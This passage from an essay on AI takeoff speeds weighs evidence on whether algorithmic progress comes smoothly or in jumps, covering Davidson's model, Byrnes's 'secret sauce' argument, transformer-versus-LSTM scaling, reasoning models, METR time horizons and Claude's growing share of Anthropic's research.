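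Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs that someone could have made years earlier are rare in very profitable technologies. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, and compares the missing algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved by 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. An algorithm that takes a long time to find may still be simple, just as many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to find. Byrnes expected LLMs to do little of the searching and to remain research aids like search engines and programming libraries, but AI has plainly gone beyond that. If AI helps find the next paradigm, the discovery will be partly a product of the feedback loop that Davidson models. Byrnes replies that he doesn't much mind who finds it, because the danger he worries about begins afterwards.

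### Would a weaker version come first?

In the most detailed reply, a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* applies Christiano's reasoning to the new paradigm. The commenter expects someone to have an inefficient version of the algorithm before anyone has the complete one. Developers would combine it with LLMs, give it far more human data to imitate than any person sees, and run it on the largest clusters available. The commenter predicts that more than a year before a gaming computer could train a superintelligence, a much bigger machine will have trained a system that can automate large parts of AI research.

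The same comment disputes that a simple core leads to quick progress. Thirty pages might be enough to explain the core of a modern LLM, but getting from there to today's systems took years of research. The comment also suggests that the first brain-like systems might need 1,000 times more compute than a human lifetime of learning. Closing that gap would take a lot of ordinary algorithmic work, which could be the bottleneck that Byrnes could not find. Byrnes answers such arguments by pointing to some 100,000 neuroscience papers, which he expects to supply the missing details once people understand the outline. That might happen, but an engineer can't necessarily work out what to build from a precise description of a neuron.

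AlphaZero only partly supports Byrnes's argument. The commenter estimates that each tenfold increase in AlphaZero's compute added 2 to 4 standard deviations of human playing strength. At that rate, going from a skilled player to far beyond the best human would take 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI in general, the commenter expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase near the top of the human range. The same climb of 5.5 standard deviations would then take about 4.6 orders of magnitude more compute, or roughly 40,000 times as much.

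Other readers of *Foom & Doom 1* dispute the premise that a better algorithm remains to be found. One points out that several alternatives to the transformer, the standard LLM design, match it without substantially beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another replies that these alternatives may share a limitation because they share a general approach. The evidence fits both views, since nobody has tried the approach Byrnes has in mind. A third reader thinks that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does and that the missing piece lies in other parts of the brain, so AGI might be an LLM with something added. A sudden jump would still be possible, and might be worse, because developers could add the missing piece directly to the world's largest systems.

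Readers also disagree about whether such an insight is likely soon. One commenter sees no reason to expect it within ten years, because neuroscience has long existed as a field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm. Another replies that experiments at the right scale have only just become cheap. A training run of 3e23 FLOP, a rough estimate of the computation in a human lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030.

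At the 2025 price, the run that Byrnes imagines would cost about $13,000, and one 300 times larger would cost $4 million, which many companies could pay the same week. So the AlphaZero estimate implies a slower takeoff only if the first working version is expensive. If that version needs a giant cluster to reach human level, its developers will have to wait for more chips or better code before they can go much further, and other people will have time to notice. But if it runs on a desktop computer, existing data centres could make it thousands of times larger.

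## Have algorithmic advances been smooth enough for the model?

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, by an outside reviewer who follows machine-learning research closely, praises Davidson's analysis but expects reality to depart from it. The reviewer argues that some of the most important recent advances do not look like savings in compute. The main example is chain of thought, or written-out reasoning, which the reviewer compares to the step from quick intuition to deliberate thinking. The reviewer thinks that counting the FLOP needed to reach a fixed score misses what this trick does, since the prompt gets the model to produce a different kind of text rather than the same text with less compute. The reviewer adds that another such trick, or a better architecture, might bring AGI this decade.

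Without such a trick, the same reviewer expects takeoff to be slower than Davidson's model predicts, because the effective FLOP gap may be wider than 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The gap should run from the easiest tasks for AI to the hardest. Progress within one field, such as Go, is weak evidence of its size, because AI had already crossed the whole human range in some fields without entering it in others. The reviewer treats most of the remaining estimates as lower limits and says Davidson should take the largest instead of averaging them. The spread among language tasks and the extra compute needed to learn by trial and error might together exceed 8 OOMs. At half an OOM a year, Davidson's average pace without help from AI, 8 OOMs would take 16 years. The reviewer's case for a fast takeoff therefore depends on advances that the model leaves out.

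### Reasoning models as a test

In 2022, researchers described chain of thought as a way of prompting existing models. From September 2024, developers released "reasoning models", trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. If a single advance could break the trend in algorithmic progress, this was a good candidate.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. That is 1 OOM, or two years of progress at Davidson's average pace. It is far short of the ten years he requires for a substantial discontinuity, but it is a quarter of his best-guess gap. Reasoning models also cost more to run, which can delay automation, and a multiplier on training compute does not include that cost.

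General capability trends did accelerate at about the right time. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. It also found that growth in the "time horizon" measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

An AI's time horizon is the length of the longest tasks it can reliably complete, measured by how long they take a person. METR hired programmers and timed them, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took people about eight hours. GPT-2 could complete tasks that take a person about two seconds, and GPT-5 could complete tasks that take about three hours. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), the horizon used to double every seven months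 and now doubles every four. Its yearly growth has therefore risen from about 3.3-fold to eightfold.

These are changes of slope, with the gains spread over two years and many releases. A jump would have put one model far above the old line, and progress might then have continued at the old rate. Reasoning models may not have caused all of the change. The break in Epoch AI's index came about five months before the first public reasoning model, although such breaks are hard to date precisely.

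The reviewer was right that chain of thought mattered more than a small reduction in compute, and the prediction about AGI still has several years to come true. But getting a large gain from chain of thought took more than two years and a new kind of training. An index that averages many benchmarks could also hide a jump in one ability. Gundlach and colleagues themselves think that FLOP efficiency captures only part of algorithmic progress, because some methods make a model more useful without reducing the compute needed to train it.

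### Advances that gain value with scale

The reviewer's other technical objection concerns Davidson's formula, which multiplies hardware by software. The reviewer thinks software acts more like an exponent on hardware, so that a better algorithm is worth more on a larger training run. The evidence comes from a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, who compared two network designs, the LSTM and the transformer that largely replaced it. In both designs, the part of the error that training can remove falls as a power of compute. The exponent is −0.167 for LSTMs and −0.197 for transformers, and the ratio between them is 1.18. The two curves cross at 3.5e18 FLOP, which gives:

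LSTM compute / 3.5e18 = (transformer compute / 3.5e18)^1.18

The left-hand side contains the compute an LSTM would need to match the transformer on the right. Plugging in different training run sizes gives these results.

| Transformer training run, FLOP | Compute an LSTM would need, relative to the transformer |
|---|---|
| 3.5e18 | 1× |
| 1e24 | about 10× |
| 1e30 | about 115× |
| 1e36 | about 1,400× |

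The transformer's advantage grows by a factor of (10^12)^0.18, or about 150, between 1e24 FLOP, the scale of the largest runs when the reviewer wrote, and 1e36, Davidson's median for AGI. Someone who measured the advantage at 1e24 and treated it as constant would underestimate it by that factor at 1e36. The reviewer suggests that three such advances might come before AGI, which would increase the error to a factor of about three million. If each advance raised the exponent again, the exponents would compound to 1.18³, or 1.64, and the error would be closer to a factor of 50 million.

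These numbers describe gradual growth over 12 OOMs of compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, 12 OOMs take about 20 years, and the transformer's advantage rises by about 29% a year. Each OOM of actual compute counts as 1.18 OOMs of effective compute, so developers could cross a gap of 4 OOMs with 3.4 OOMs of actual compute, which would make takeoff somewhat shorter but still continuous.

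If developers had instead kept scaling up LSTMs until their runs reached 1e30 FLOP, and only then found the transformer, they would have gained the whole 115-fold advantage, half of Davidson's gap, on their next run. The same algorithm can therefore produce a steeper slope or a jump, depending on how much compute developers already have when they find it.

Gundlach and colleagues think researchers could overlook such an algorithm for that long, because it might do worse than its rivals in small experiments and pull ahead only in large ones. The reviewer is more optimistic about testing and thinks researchers can estimate how an architecture scales using several OOMs less compute than the largest runs. That would catch a design whose advantage is already growing in small runs. Researchers would still miss an algorithm whose advantage begins only near the largest scale, but its unused gain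 would have had little room to grow.

### A few large inventions

Gundlach and colleagues tested how algorithmic gains in language models depend on scale. They removed or replaced one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the improvements they tested, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, together cut the compute needed 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate results would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even after they added other studies' estimates for better data and other changes, the total gain at small scales was less than a hundredfold. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a total improvement of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

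To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. They estimate that its advantage was about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017 and 352-fold for those of 2023. The other advance whose value depended on scale was Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between larger models and more data, which adds a factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360-fold, and the two advances account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

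Gundlach and colleagues describe algorithmic progress as much less even than a steady annual percentage suggests, with long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of architecture. The largest of those changes, a rough guide to how big a jump can be, brought a 77-fold gain. That is 1.9 OOMs, or nearly four years of progress at Davidson's average pace. If a gain of that size arrived during takeoff, it would take developers almost halfway across the 4-OOM gap.

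The same results explain why the trend can look smooth. After 2017, developers kept getting more from the transformer because they kept building larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern transformers trained on ever more compute. The efficiency of these models' algorithms grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary transformers, because nothing new has been invented. Davidson measures software against the algorithms of 2020, so his multiplier could rise in the same way without any new discovery.

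This is a problem for the feedback loop in Davidson's model. If much of the measured improvement came from larger training runs, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not repeat it and would have to find new architectures. That would make a smooth software explosion less likely and make the outcome depend more on rare inventions.

However, the 352-fold figure is an extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 has about 6,000 times as many. A small error in the exponent would greatly change the result, and more careful tuning might have helped the LSTMs. The estimates also leave a factor of 6.5 unexplained and stop in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

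### The speed was further off than the shape

The reviewer also complained that nobody had validated the model, and suggested looking for early predictions to check. John Crox did something close to this in 2025 by comparing Cotra and Davidson's forecasts with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Scott Alexander summarises the results in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of compute, but algorithms improved about threefold a year instead of the 1.3-fold they had forecast.

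Effective compute takes 7.2 years to grow by 4 orders of magnitude at the expected rate and 3.9 years at the measured rate, before any extra help from AI. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the resulting date for AGI was 2030. Correcting the rate makes AI progress much faster without adding a jump.

Davidson's equations can accommodate the faster rate. A threefold improvement each year is a continuous growth rate of 110%. If research spending grows at 25% a year, as Davidson assumes after investors wake up to AI, this requires returns of 4.4, within the range of 0.8 to 5 that he sampled. If research spending grew faster, lower returns would be enough.

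Alexander traces the error to Cotra's reliance on progress in image recognition. He says later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. The reviewer's exponent formula predicted a difference in this direction, because harder tasks need larger training runs, where better algorithms save more compute. The reviewer therefore found a real weakness in the model, but correcting it changes the rate of progress more than its continuity.

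### Claude's share of research at Anthropic

A more recent measure appears to have risen suddenly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people supervised the work.

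Anthropic's 26% figure does not mean that Claude has passed Davidson's 20% threshold, which covers tasks across the whole economy. Open Philanthropy estimated that automating even 1% of those tasks would add about $0.5 trillion a year to world output. Anthropic's figure covers one company's research, and leading a project under supervision is different from replacing the staff. Davidson has a separate measure for AI research, but it includes hardware as well as software. The 26% could also understate what Claude can do, because it also contributes to projects that people lead.

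The rise from under 1% to 26% doesn't show that Claude's underlying ability jumped either, because a modest, gradual improvement can produce a steep rise in a measure of whole projects. Suppose a project has 40 steps and Claude can lead it only if it gets every step right. With 89% reliability on each step, Claude would complete about 1% of projects. With 96.7%, it would complete 26%. This arithmetic is only an illustration, since people and models can correct mistakes in real projects. Anthropic has also tested single steps. According to The Next Web, Claude's choice of what to do next at difficult points in research matched a human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

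Outside evidence about how much Claude speeds up research is limited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Researchers at both organisations were also very uncertain how to interpret what they had seen. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

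Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if the code was as good as before and no wordier, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast.

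Both could be right, because researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that labour would have to speed up about fivefold to double the overall pace of AI progress. By its account, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model implies about eightfold, and Anthropic's own estimate implies about fortyfold. This wide disagreement over how much the shortage of chips holds research back matters a great deal for the speed of takeoff, but it concerns feedback rather than sudden insights.

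### Newer models and older forecasts

Later forecasters have mostly continued to treat algorithmic progress as smooth. In his review of Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model, the economist Ben Golub describes it as combining a compute-based account of AI development with a model of automation and the wider economy. Gundlach and colleagues list GATE and *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, among forecasts that assume smooth exponential gains in training efficiency at every scale of compute. Another reviewer of GATE, Ryan Greenblatt, could not tell how it handles falling returns to software research as algorithms approach their limits, or how AI becomes better at research as training runs grow. Both questions concern the shape of a continuous curve, so answering them would not add a jump to the model.

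Davidson's 2025 work at the research organisation Forethought was about a software intelligence explosion. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) defines this as a series of rapid algorithmic advances that make AI more capable, so despite its name it doesn't require a single key breakthrough, or "secret sauce".

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky argues that Open Philanthropy let bad estimates of when AGI would arrive, especially Cotra's median of about 30 years, guide its funding. He asked readers to correct him, and one reported that in 2017 eight researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had given median dates that centred on 2034. Another still considered a date near 2050 reasonable for AI that transforms the economy. The argument is mainly about dates and funding, and an estimate can be decades too late even if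 progress is perfectly smooth.

Yudkowsky had expected a paradigm change that couldn't be expressed as a gain in efficiency, but Alexander wrote in February 2026 that none had occurred. He found the 2024 bend interesting but too small to count. He also gave Yudkowsky credit for arguing that AGI would come sooner than Cotra thought, either because deep learning would succeed early or because someone would find a new paradigm. Alexander thought the first of these had happened.

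Scaling and refining existing methods has produced a great deal of general ability, which is hard to reconcile with the secret-sauce argument's premise that more compute adds little general ability before the key insight. This record is weaker evidence against a future jump, because someone who expects a new paradigm to arrive without warning would also expect the old trends to continue until it does.

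David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Astral Codex Ten, raised a different problem, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 OOMs less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that such comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Davidson uses Cotra's distribution for the AGI threshold and then counts all software progress since 2020 towards reaching it. If the threshold was never tied to the algorithms of 2020, nobody knows how much of that progress to count, and the revised date of 2030 is less certain than the measured growth rates suggest.
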